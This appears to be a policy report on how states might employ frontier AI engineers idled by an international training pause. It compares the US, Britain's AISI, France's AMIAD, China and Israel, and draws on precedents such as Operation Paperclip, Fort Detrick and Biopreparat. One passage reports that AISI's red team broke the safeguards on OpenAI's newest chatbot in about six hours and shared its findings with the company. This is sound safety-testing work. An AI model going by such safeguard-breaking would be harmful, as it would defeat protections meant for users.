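The larger budget equals the combined maximum value of the Pentagon's four AI contracts from 2025, and the smaller is half that. The cost per engineer is based on Anthropic's average spending per employee. In the low case, the government covers the whole package, including shares. In the high case, it covers only cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes, and the company decides what to do about shares. Neither case includes computing costs.

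The contract route keeps more people mainly because it requires less of them. An engineer who would never take a federal job might happily test models for the government without changing employers. Most foreign engineers could also take part. Funding would then be the limit. An extra $100 million a year would keep 78 more engineers if the government paid their full cost, or about 210 if it paid only the cash part.

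Federal employees would cost less than contractors. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of each federal post at $350,000 a year, so 702 hires would cost about $246 million a year, while the same number of contract engineers would cost between $333 million and $899 million. But the comparison matters only if that many engineers would take the federal jobs.

Verification would still need federal hires, and in the low case 64 would be available, fewer than the 100 posts in the smallest estimate.

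## Are other governments better placed to hire their own engineers?

The American estimate of 60 to 700 hires in a year depends on American rules, so other governments might do better. Britain has already persuaded people from leading AI companies to take public jobs at a fraction of their old pay. A French military agency trains large models on its own classified supercomputer. China can use its engineers through contracts and joint laboratories without hiring them. But Israel is the only state publicly reported to have moved company engineers onto military AI quickly, and it did so by calling up reservists during a war.

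### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-documented case of frontier AI staff taking lower pay to do public work. It had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI itself counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. By either count, it is much larger than CAISI, its American counterpart.

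Britain hired these people without outbidding Washington. Below the senior leaders, staff at the AI Security Institute earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000, which is almost exactly the General Schedule ceiling. The institute's *Sub Team Lead*, an advertisement for a senior post on the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, offers £105,000 to £145,000, including a technical allowance. Yet The New York Times reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty".

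The newspaper doesn't give a number for "many", and nobody seems to have published how many of the recruits had trained large models. Recruiting is still difficult, even for a famous institute that needs only a hundred or so people. The people who joined over nearly three years were presumably the keenest. AISI's record is therefore good evidence that a government can hire frontier staff at a salary of $195,000, but not that several hundred would accept it in the same year.

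AISI has some advantages over American agencies that are unrelated to pay. Unlike CAISI, it can hire foreigners. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads its red team, is an American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. The work is also civilian and highly technical. Davies's team recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then shared its findings with the company. Recruits work under people who understand them, since AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

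Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, gave up a large gain by selling his early stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Ignoring dilution, shares worth £10,000 at the earlier valuation would be worth more than £2 million at the later one.

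AISI would be a poor place for a pretraining team to keep its skills current. Its researchers spend their time testing finished models and don't receive information about how companies train their top ones. That suits a government that wants the pause to last, because an engineer who worked there for five years would be unavailable to a secret project and out of practice at training models.

Size is the main obstacle. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has far more frontier training staff than most countries. If a third of the 1,135 people named as contributors to Gemini 1.5 work in London, which is only an assumption, they outnumber AISI's staff by more than three to one.

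### GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence

AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and some of his staff came from the intelligence services. Movement in the other direction is harder to document because GCHQ doesn't publish its AI headcount. GCHQ's vetting and citizenship rules are also much stricter than AISI's.

GCHQ has long struggled to match private-sector pay. In 2011 its director, Iain Lobban, told parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that he couldn't compete with salaries at companies like Google and Amazon, and that he was losing internet specialists every month, some for three times their pay. That evidence is old, but the gap for people who train frontier models is now far wider than three to one.

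The Ministry of Defence also pays less than AISI. In 2025 it opened a fast route into the armed forces for cyber specialists, cutting their basic training from ten weeks to about one month. The scheme shows that a military can shorten its procedures when it wants people badly enough. But recruits have to serve in uniform, and the starting salary was just over £40,000, with up to £25,000 more for scarce skills. Even the best-paid recruit would earn about £65,000, less than half of AISI's top rate.

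Britain has a suitable machine in Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. At the speed assumed earlier for the American laboratories, it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. It belongs to a civilian university, so a British engineer could work near it without joining the military or GCHQ.

### France's defense AI agency

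France instead built its team inside the defense ministry. The Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) opened in May 2024 near Rennes, in Brittany. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told members of parliament that AMIAD started with about 50 experts from existing ministry teams, hired another 50 to 60 in a few months, and had 105 staff on January 1, 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). The goal was 300 in 2026.

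To get there, AMIAD had to add 195 people in two years, or about eight a month, close to its early pace. In March 2026 it was still aiming for 300 by the end of the year, according to *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026), a profile from AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence officers. In *Ingénieur en développement embarqué expert F/H*, an advertisement for a job starting in October 2026, AMIAD promises "more than 300" colleagues by 2027. There seems to be no recent public count, so it is unclear how close the agency is to its target.

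Rondepierre told the committee that salary was no longer an obstacle to hiring, though he could not match private companies and didn't think he should. AMIAD uses a state pay scale for digital jobs, set out in Fonction publique's *Référentiel de rémunération et mode opératoire facilitant le recrutement des agents contractuels*. A data scientist with under five years' experience earns €51,000 to €66,000, and one with more than 20 years can earn up to €126,500. These limits are less strict than the American ones, because a ministry can exceed them without a new law if its budget controller approves.

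His optimism probably applies to younger people than the ones a rival would worry about. AMIAD's *Ingénieur IA spécialisé en modèles de fondation F/H* job is for someone with up to five years' experience, including at least a year of deep learning projects and large-scale training. Rondepierre expected many of his recruits to leave for major AI companies and planned the agency with that in mind. A pause would make it much harder for them to move to those companies and might bring some of them back.

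The same advertisement describes work that few defense agencies offer so openly. The engineer would design and train large foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The training data would be the ministry's own, including text, code, radar images, electromagnetic signals and underwater sound. A pretraining specialist could do this job without further training, which isn't true of the American War Force posts.

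It is also the kind of work a pause might forbid. In January 2025 Rondepierre said that retraining one large language model in a reasonable time would take the agency's entire computer. France has since installed Asgard, a classified supercomputer that was training models on secret data by June 2026, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026). AMIAD's advertisement lists it as "1024 Nvidia DGX B200". A DGX B200 is an eight-chip server, but the phrase more likely means 1,024 chips. At the H100's speed, that many chips would reach the draft treaty's inspection threshold of 10²² FLOP in under three hours, and 10²⁴ in about 11 days. The B200 is faster, so it would take less time.

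Vetting in France is not clearly quicker than in the United States. All the AMIAD posts described here require a clearance. The ministry's security service has three months to give its opinion on a Secret clearance and six months for Très Secret, and in February 2023 the minister said that it met these deadlines more than 95% of the time. The deadlines run from when the service receives the request to when it gives its opinion, and another authority then makes the final decision. Blanchet's parliamentary question, *Lenteurs dans les procédures d'habilitations de sécurité OTAN*, which the minister was answering, put the usual wait at six to nine months, and at more than a year for some French candidates for NATO posts. In 2026 an amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed faster clearances in a crisis, including for the staff of defense subcontractors.

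France can also use AI engineers' work without hiring them, by contracting with their employers. The defense ministry has a three-year agreement, managed by AMIAD, with Mistral AI, the country's leading model developer, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The uses include drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, as Thierry (2026) reports in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*. In June 2026 the defense minister named military AI an essential security interest, which lets the ministry bypass normal purchasing rules. She said this could cut some delays from months to weeks, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle : L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). The decision applies only to purchases of AI built into systems for using or stopping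 force. Still, a government that can sign a contract with an AI company in weeks can give that company's engineers work much sooner than it could hire them.

### China's laboratories, universities and contracts

Chinese agencies publish much less about hiring. There seems to be no public count of the AI engineers in China's military laboratories, and no reliable figures for their pay or how long their vetting takes. Most of what outsiders know is about institutions and contracts.

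Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s, China makes civilian companies and universities share technology, equipment and expertise with the armed forces. Seven universities under the industry ministry, often called the Seven Sons of National Defence, do much of the military research. In 2020 researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied where graduates of leading universities went to work, and found that about three quarters of those recruited by state defense companies came from the Seven Sons. A professor at one of these universities can spend years on a weapons project while remaining a university employee.

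China's military also has its own researchers. It runs the National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe supercomputers, and in 2018 it set up two Beijing centers for AI and unmanned systems with about 100 researchers each. Those figures are eight years old, but at the time the centers were roughly as large as AISI and AMIAD are known to have been, so the military's own AI research did not look unusually big.

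State laboratories let company engineers use government computers. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen, and Huawei trained a language model with 200 billion parameters on the laboratory's cluster of Huawei chips. Later that year the laboratory worked with Baidu on a larger model. The engineers remained employed and paid by their companies. Both projects were civilian, and the teams published their methods.

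The military works with companies mainly by buying from them. The Georgetown center later examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Traditional state defense companies and institutes still led, but most of the organizations that won more than one contract were newer suppliers that declared no state ownership. The notices don't show how many engineers worked on each project, or whether any of them had trained a frontier model.

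There is no public evidence that a Chinese frontier company has transferred a large training team to military work, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. If a pause idled the teams at DeepSeek or Alibaba, the companies would probably keep them on the payroll and assign them to state projects, much like the American contract route. Local governments and state funds could help pay for this without a public fight over the budget. Setting it up could plausibly take only weeks, but there is no known case of China trying it with engineers like these.

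### Israel's reservists

Israel offers better evidence that a government can bring in engineers quickly. Many of its technology workers did their compulsory service in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and remain in the reserves. In March 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit had built a language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. Reservists with experience at Google, Meta and Microsoft, called up after the attacks of October 2023, helped with the work. They didn't need to apply for jobs, and most would have been vetted during their earlier service.

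The reported training data was about 100 billion words, or perhaps 140 billion tokens. Training a model with only 12 billion parameters once on that much text would take 10²² FLOP. A single intelligence unit could therefore reach the draft treaty's inspection threshold by meeting its ordinary needs.

The reports relied partly on unnamed sources and didn't include the number of engineers who took part. Israel was also at war, and the public accepted long reserve duty that it might not accept for the sake of a treaty. Few other countries have trained and vetted so many of their software engineers in advance.

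### Do authoritarian states have the advantage?

The comparison so far only partly supports the claim that China can simply order its engineers into state service while democracies have to persuade theirs. People who doubt that a pause could work often make this argument.

| | Britain | France | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Up to £145,000 at AISI, less in the military | Up to €126,500 for a data scientist, more with approval | Company pay can continue under contracts | State replaces reservists' salaries up to a limit |
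| Vetting | Light for some civilian work, slow for intelligence | Three or six months, plus the final decision | Not public | Mostly done during earlier service |
| Work on offer | Testing models, intelligence, cyber defense | Training models on secret data, robotics | Contracts and joint research | Models for intelligence |
| Known computing | 5,448 chips at Bristol | Asgard, probably 1,024 chips | State clusters, current sizes mostly unknown | Not public |
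| Power to direct people | Little in peacetime | Requisition by decree in a serious threat | Broad, especially after mobilization | Reserve call-up |

China has wide formal powers to compel its citizens' help. Under a 2010 law, once the state declares mobilization it can assign defense duties to most adults of working age, and a 2017 law obliges citizens and organizations to assist the intelligence services. Officials also use informal pressure. In early 2025 news organizations reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. During a pause, a government that can keep engineers from leaving has less need to hire them. Democracies would find it very hard to impose similar travel restrictions.

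Even if China can keep engineers in the country, however, it may still have trouble getting them into state jobs. In 2018 a rocket engineer named Zhang Xiaoping left a state institute in Xi'an for a private company, reportedly for several times his salary. The institute went to arbitration to get him back and argued that his departure could harm the country's Moon program. This suggests that Chinese officials couldn't simply send engineers wherever they wanted, but it was a single case in peacetime, and the government has since tightened its control of technology companies.

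Democracies also have more formal power to compel service than the argument implies. France can requisition individuals by decree when a threat to the nation is serious enough, though a court might not accept that a voluntary treaty had created such a threat. Israel, an electoral democracy, has the best-documented rapid call-up of AI engineers. Its advantage came from conscription and vetting people years before it needed them.

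Compulsion also works better for some jobs than for others. A manager can check whether a conscripted engineer has kept a computing cluster running, but will find it much harder to tell whether a researcher who resents the assignment is holding back a good idea. China could probably place its engineers faster than the United States could, and it could certainly stop more of them from going abroad, but there is very little evidence that it would get better work from them.

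### Why unequal speed would matter to an agreement

If two states join the same pause, the one that hires its idled engineers faster could be more prepared to resume training. Suppose the pause idles 1,000 engineers in each state, and each month 5% of those still without a suitable post leave for unrelated careers. If one state signs contracts with the engineers' companies after one month, it keeps 950, while a state that takes a year to hire them has about 540 left, who no longer work as teams.

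The gap grows slowly. If the agreement collapsed after three months, the slower state would be only slightly behind, because it would still have about 860 engineers within reach, many of them at their old companies and near the old chips. After several years, the state that kept its teams together could restart much sooner, provided it had given them work close enough to training to keep their skills fresh.

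For the United States and China, chips might matter more than this difference in people. Both would probably still have the few hundred specialists that a frontier project needs, even after heavy losses. France starts with far fewer, so losing half of them could end its ability to train a frontier model. Smaller parties therefore have more reason to pay for early placements and to refuse a pause that doesn't fund those placements.

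Slow hiring hurts inspection first, because inspection needs experts in the first months of a pause. A state short of experts might rush engineers into defense agencies, and rivals could take this as preparation for breakout. Negotiators could reduce the pressure to do this by letting every party pay companies to keep their teams from the day the pause begins, on the same published terms. China and France already have much of what they would need to do this, but the United States would first have to get the money from Congress.

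## What happened when states gave defense jobs to scientists from halted programs?

In the five cases below, a defeat, a treaty or a government's own decision stopped, or was supposed to stop, a weapons program, and the state had to decide what to do with the people who knew how to run it. The results varied widely. A half-idle team of rocket engineers went on to launch the first American satellite, while most of the scientists at the main US biological weapons laboratory had left within about two years.

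### German rocket engineers in Texas

Germany's defeat in May 1945 ended the program that built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Enscore (1998) explains in *Operation Paperclip at Fort Bliss* that the German army had pursued rockets partly as a substitute for artillery, which the Treaty of Versailles restricted after the First World War.

The US Army wanted to use the German rocket engineers' knowledge and keep them away from the Soviet Union. With advice from Wernher von Braun, their technical director, it chose people who could work as a complete team. By February 1946 it had 118 of them at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the number later reached about 127. They came under Operation Paperclip, which brought 642 German and Austrian specialists in many fields to the United States by the end of 1952. The effort to keep such people from the Soviet Union only partly worked, since the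 Soviets moved more than 2,000 German specialists to their own territory in October 1946.

For almost five years the German team at Fort Bliss had no major missile to develop. Its members arrived on six-month contracts and lived in wartime barracks. They couldn't see technical journals or meet American experts, so they gave one another lectures. Thirty went to the nearby White Sands range to assemble and launch captured V-2s and train Americans to do the same. General Electric took over after the 13th launch, and some of the Germans began designing an experimental missile called Hermes II. The Army never had the money for proper laboratories. It later cut Hermes II back to engine work and canceled it in 1952.

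The engineers kept their skills anyway. In 1950 the Army moved them to Huntsville, Alabama, where they helped develop the Redstone missile, and in January 1958 they put the first American satellite into orbit. Enscore calls the Texas years a time of "unprecedented achievement", which seems overstated given what happened to Hermes II. But the Army had kept the team together and let it work with real rockets, and the field hadn't moved far ahead.

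No treaty stopped the United States from building missiles, but the Army kept its German rocket engineers secret because it feared that Americans would object to employing recent enemies. It announced their presence only in December 1946. The fear was reasonable, since concentration camp prisoners had built the V-2s and thousands of those prisoners had died. Officials also softened the security files of some recruits who had been Nazis so that those recruits could stay in the country. An agency that badly wanted a particular AI engineer might be tempted to bend its own vetting rules in the same way.

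### American weapons laboratories without tests

The closest precedent for a pause in AI training is a halt to nuclear tests, which prevents the decisive experiment but leaves the laboratories and existing weapons in place. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried this with an informal moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. According to the National Security Archive, their attempt to negotiate a full test ban failed.

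The American weapons laboratories kept designing weapons during the moratorium on nuclear tests. Starting in 1960, Los Alamos also secretly ran a few dozen "hydronuclear" experiments, in which conventional explosives compressed so little nuclear material that it released less energy than a pound of TNT. President Eisenhower accepted that these were not nuclear tests, so the moratorium allowed them. Los Alamos did not publish an account of them until 1987.

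The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on September 1, 1961, with the first of dozens of explosions. The United States held an underground test two weeks later but did not begin a new series of atmospheric weapons tests until the following April. In March 1962, President Kennedy said a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He was defending his decision to resume atmospheric tests, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But the delay suggests that keeping the designers wasn't enough, because a large test also needs crews, aircraft and instruments.

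In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government adopt four "safeguards", reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. One was to maintain modern laboratories that would "attract, retain, and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources". Another was to maintain the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

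The laboratories stayed busy because the treaty allowed underground tests, which became routine. But President Ford weakened the safeguard of readiness for atmospheric tests in 1976, partly because of its cost, and Congress barred any spending on it in 1993. A team kept in reserve to restart AI training might likewise seem essential in the year of the agreement but a waste of money ten years later.

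Underground tests also stopped after September 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. The next year it set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, partly to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Scientists in the program use supercomputers, powerful lasers and non-nuclear experiments to check that aging warheads still work. A test ban still allows them plenty of work. A modern warhead has about 6,000 components, and a ban restricts testing only of those in the nuclear subsystem, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

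Even so, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes earlier findings that the laboratories were losing top technical staff and struggling to replace them, partly because private companies offered better careers and the program's future was in doubt. Most reviews still rated the workforce highly but raised concerns about the future. Someone who was 30 at the September 1992 test is now 64, so most of the people who designed a weapon and then saw it tested have retired or soon will.

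Stewardship cost roughly $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s. By 2024 Congress was spending more than $19 billion a year on nuclear weapons work, though much of that paid for rebuilt warheads and new factories. The 1990s budget would pay for about 3,500 AI engineers at Anthropic's average cost per employee, more than the 3,000 in the earlier hiring estimate. A government could therefore afford a reserve of AI engineers if it valued them as highly as its nuclear designers.

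Promises to the laboratories have also been a way to win votes for a treaty. President Clinton attached six safeguards to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* shows that one of them repeated the 1963 language about attracting scientists almost word for word. Even with the safeguards, only 48 senators voted for the treaty in 1999, and it needed 67. An AI agreement submitted to the Senate as a treaty would need the same two-thirds majority, and its supporters could offer defense jobs for idled engineers to win votes.

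### Fort Detrick after biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program without waiting for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. At the time of Nixon's decision, the Army's main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, had about 1,800 civilian employees. Scientific advisers wanted the government to keep the staff together and give them a new national mission, such as finding a cure for cancer.

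The government took almost two years to decide. GAO's *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs* gives several reasons. The health department was interested but had no firm plan or money, and a proposal in Congress for $15 million failed. No agency wanted to be the landlord of a site that needed 300 people just to run it. Health officials also disliked the association with germ warfare.

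By April 1971, 975 employees remained. Their number had fallen by about 3.5% a month, including layoffs, which is not far from the 5% assumed earlier for idled AI engineers without a suitable post. By December, 570 were left, and only 147 of them worked in the Army's research programs.

The same presidential decision had a much better result at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where the Army made biological weapons with a staff of about 300. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already wanted a center for testing the safety of food and drugs. It asked for the site in January 1971, met Army officials within two weeks and planned to keep all the scientists. The transfer was easier because Pine Bluff's laboratories were far smaller than Fort Detrick's, but also because the FDA had a plan and a budget before the staff had left. GAO recommended that in future the government consider paying to keep valuable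 teams intact until a new user was ready.

In October 1971, Nixon went to Fort Detrick to announce the cancer center. In *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick, Maryland*, he spoke of scientists turning from weapons to saving lives, but most of the weapons scientists had already left. The center opened in the program's old buildings in June 1972, under a private contractor and with 21 employees. It had grown to 850 employees by 1977, according to DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*.

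Some weapons knowledge survived at Fort Detrick because the Army kept a defensive program there. William Patrick, who had led weapons development at the site, worked on biological defense until 1986. He later helped question a senior Soviet defector about the Soviet program. Few people who had never made such weapons could have judged the answers, which is also a reason to use people who once trained AI models as AI inspectors.

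Nixon invited foreign scientists, including Soviet scientists, to the new center. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation there and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had barely begun, so the visitors saw laboratories much as the Army had left them. Openness was unlikely to persuade the Soviet government anyway, because it was expanding its own secret program.

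### Biopreparat

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet biological weapons research stagnated in the late 1960s and that some commanders considered ending it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped save it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and he seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay to modernize the field only if he presented genetic engineering as a source of weapons. Idled AI researchers could face a similar temptation if a military program offered their only chance of a large training run.

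The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built a much larger weapons program. A large part of it belonged to Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to its former deputy director Ken Alibek (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). The convention had no inspections and allowed work on vaccines and other defenses, so Biopreparat could plausibly explain much of its equipment.

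Some recruits didn't know they were joining a biological weapons program. In 1974 the Soviet defense ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, and he recruited 400 scientists for what he believed was basic research. He learned its real purpose only after the laboratory was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). The KGB told Soviet scientists who knew about the weapons work that the Americans were still developing biological weapons too.

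Outsiders had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed a program ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the program had broken the convention and ordered it to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again denied the violation.

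Yeltsin's order created the same staffing problem that a training pause would, but in a collapsing economy. Biopreparat's center at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, and 28% of its scientists with doctorates. Some directors dismissed junior staff to keep their best people. Iran reportedly offered former weapons scientists up to $5,000 a month. Senior researchers in Russia were supposed to earn about $100 a month at the time, and often didn't receive even that.

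Such offers did not cause the mass departure that Western governments had feared. Russian scientists told reporters in 1998 that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran, but most scientists apparently preferred to stay near their families. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States and other governments funded, also gave former weapons scientists grants of $400 to $700 a month for peaceful research. These grants were much smaller than the Iranian offers, so governments may be able to keep most people without matching the highest offer. AI engineers would be harder to keep, however, because many already live abroad and can do much of their work over the internet.

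Nobody knows how many former weapons scientists the grants failed to reach. A later GAO review found that about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists from all the former Soviet weapons programs worked on American-funded projects in 2000. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) warned that the grants could help Russia maintain its weapons facilities and its scientists' ability to develop weapons. American officials replied that joint projects gave them access to once-secret laboratories. Russia opened most of the civilian institutes that received aid but refused access to the military ones, according to the Acronym Institute.

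### Iran after the AMAD project

Iran's AMAD project is the most disputed of the five cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, concluded in December 2015 that before the end of 2003 Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear bomb. The agency found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and the acquisition of some technical skills. Iran denies that it ever had a nuclear weapons program and told the agency that the AMAD project had not existed. In 1970 Iran became a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build nuclear weapons.

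According to the IAEA, senior Iranian officials ordered a halt to the project in late 2003, and staff stayed on to record what they had achieved. The physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the project, then headed a series of smaller organizations under the defense ministry and its university. In 2011 he took charge of a new ministry research body known by its Persian initials, SPND.

The US government said in 2019 that SPND employed as many as 1,500 people, including many who had worked on nuclear weapons. No outsider has published a reliable count of those who came from AMAD. American officials said they did research with both civilian and military uses, some of which could help in building a bomb. The IAEA found that some weapons-related activities had continued after 2003, but saw no credible sign of any after 2009. The evidence that the defense ministry kept some of the experts is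 good, but the evidence that it kept them in order to build a bomb later is much weaker.

Most of what outsiders know comes from foreign intelligence services, IAEA inspections and an archive that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Israel says the archive contains plans to split AMAD's work after the halt into open projects that had an innocent explanation and secret ones that had none. Iran calls the documents forgeries. The IAEA reported in May 2025 that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of a structured program that lasted until the early 2000s. That finding supports the general account of AMAD but is little evidence of what its former staff have done since.

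Iran's rivals acted without waiting for proof. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, in an attack that Iran blamed on Israel, and Israeli strikes killed at least ten other nuclear scientists in June 2025. When a defense ministry gathers the experts from a forbidden program in one place, it gives enemies a reason for suspicion and makes the experts easier to identify and attack.

### How the five cases compare

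| Case | What stopped | Employer and staff | Later work | Treaty | Skills that survived | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rocket engineers, 1945–50 | The V-2 program | US Army, about 127 | Launching V-2s, small design projects | None on US missiles | Most, and the team stayed together | Army announcement in 1946 |
| US nuclear laboratories, 1958–61 and after 1992 | Nuclear test explosions | The same laboratories, thousands | Design, then simulation and maintenance | Informal moratorium; later a treaty the US signed but didn't ratify | Most, but experience of real tests is disappearing | Laws and budgets; some experiments secret until 1987 |
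| Fort Detrick, 1969–72 | Offensive biological weapons | Army kept 570 of about 1,800 | Biological defense; new staff did cancer research | None at first; convention in force from 1975 | Little as a team, some in the defensive program | Public announcement, press and foreign visits |
| Biopreparat, 1973–92 | Nothing until 1992 | About 40,000 | Weapons under civilian cover | Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all, and the program added new ones | Defectors |
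| Iran since 2003 | The AMAD project | SPND, up to 1,500; number from AMAD unknown | Dual-use defense research | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Disputed | Intelligence, inspections, stolen archive |

Five cases can't show how often hiring of this kind leads to cheating, especially since these are famous partly because something dramatic happened or was discovered. The table can't include states that hid their scientists successfully, and few historians would have written about states that gave them routine, legitimate work. South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, would be an obvious sixth case and might change the conclusions.

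The cases also can't show that defense jobs cause violations. Soviet leaders decided to break the convention and then hired scientists to do it, so better civilian jobs for those scientists would hardly have stopped the leaders. In three of the cases, the staff already worked for a government, so those cases are an imperfect guide to engineers who have earned a million dollars a year at a private company.

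### What carries over to AI

The contrast between Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff probably applies more strongly to AI than it did to biology. Microbiologists in 1970 had far fewer employers to choose from than AI engineers do now, yet Fort Detrick lost nearly half its staff in 17 months. An agency with a funded project on the first day of a pause would keep many more engineers than one that spent two years writing a plan. Paying AI companies to keep their teams would serve the same purpose as the temporary funding GAO proposed in 1972.

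It is less clear that AI engineers could sit idle for five years, as the Germans partly did, and then pick up where they left off. If training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, an engineer returning after five years would know only methods needing about 240 times as much computation as the newest ones. But a pause that also banned research into better training methods would slow that progress for everyone who obeyed it, so engineers' skills would become outdated mainly relative to those of engineers in a state that was cheating.

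Former staff may also matter less than they did in the earlier cases. AMAD's scientists had to write down what they knew before they moved to other work. An AI company already has most of its methods in code and records, and new staff can use existing models to understand them. Some judgment about large training runs would still be lost, but a pretraining team might be easier to rebuild than a group of warhead designers.

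American nuclear designers could keep their skills for decades without breaking the test moratorium, because nobody can carry out a full nuclear test by accident or pass it off as routine maintenance. This makes the nuclear case less reassuring for AI than it looks, since the chips that run a finished AI model can also train a new one. Biology is a closer comparison, because the same fermentation tank can produce animal feed or anthrax.

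Secret AI programs could also be much smaller than Biopreparat, and so produce fewer defectors. Suppose Biopreparat had an average of 4,500 scientists and engineers between 1973 and 1989, half of Alibek's figure. Together they would have worked 72,000 years before Pasechnik defected. At that rate, a secret project with 300 AI engineers would produce one such defector every 240 years. To produce one every five years, its engineers would have to be about 50 times as likely to defect as Biopreparat's scientists. That is possible, since Soviet weapons scientists could rarely go abroad and AI engineers often do. But a government could take away their passports, as China has reportedly done.

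## How could hired engineers end up in an exempted or covert program?

An idled engineer who joins a defense agency could return to large-scale training in three ways. Negotiators could exempt military work from the agreement. Permitted work could drift toward research that the agreement forbids. Or a government could start a covert program in violation of the agreement. Hiring idled engineers would make all three easier. It would add much more danger if skilled people, rather than chips, are the hardest thing for a secret program to get.

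### A written exemption

Governments have written military exemptions into the two best-known legal texts on AI. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, went further in its AI convention, which excludes national defense entirely and does not require a country to apply it to AI work "related to the protection of its national security interests".

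Both exemptions cover private companies. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the same is true of the convention's exemption, according to its official commentary. If a training pause copied this language, an AI company's team working on a defense contract would be as exempt as a military laboratory. The convention also excludes most research on systems that nobody can use yet. A similar clause in a training pause would exempt the activity the pause was meant to stop.

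These texts are an imperfect guide to what negotiators would do, because they deal with products and human rights and set no limit on training. The EU also has little authority over its members' defense, which is part of the justification for the exemption in *Recital 24*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Governments negotiating a pause could bind their own armed forces, as they do in arms control treaties. But defense ministries would probably ask for an exemption, and its boundaries would be hard to enforce. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal site, notes that national security is difficult to separate from ordinary public security. A model trained to find flaws in hospital software could count as either.

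The draft by Scher and colleagues has no military or government exemption. Each government promises not to train above the cap itself and to stop everyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The ban on research binds governments in the same way.

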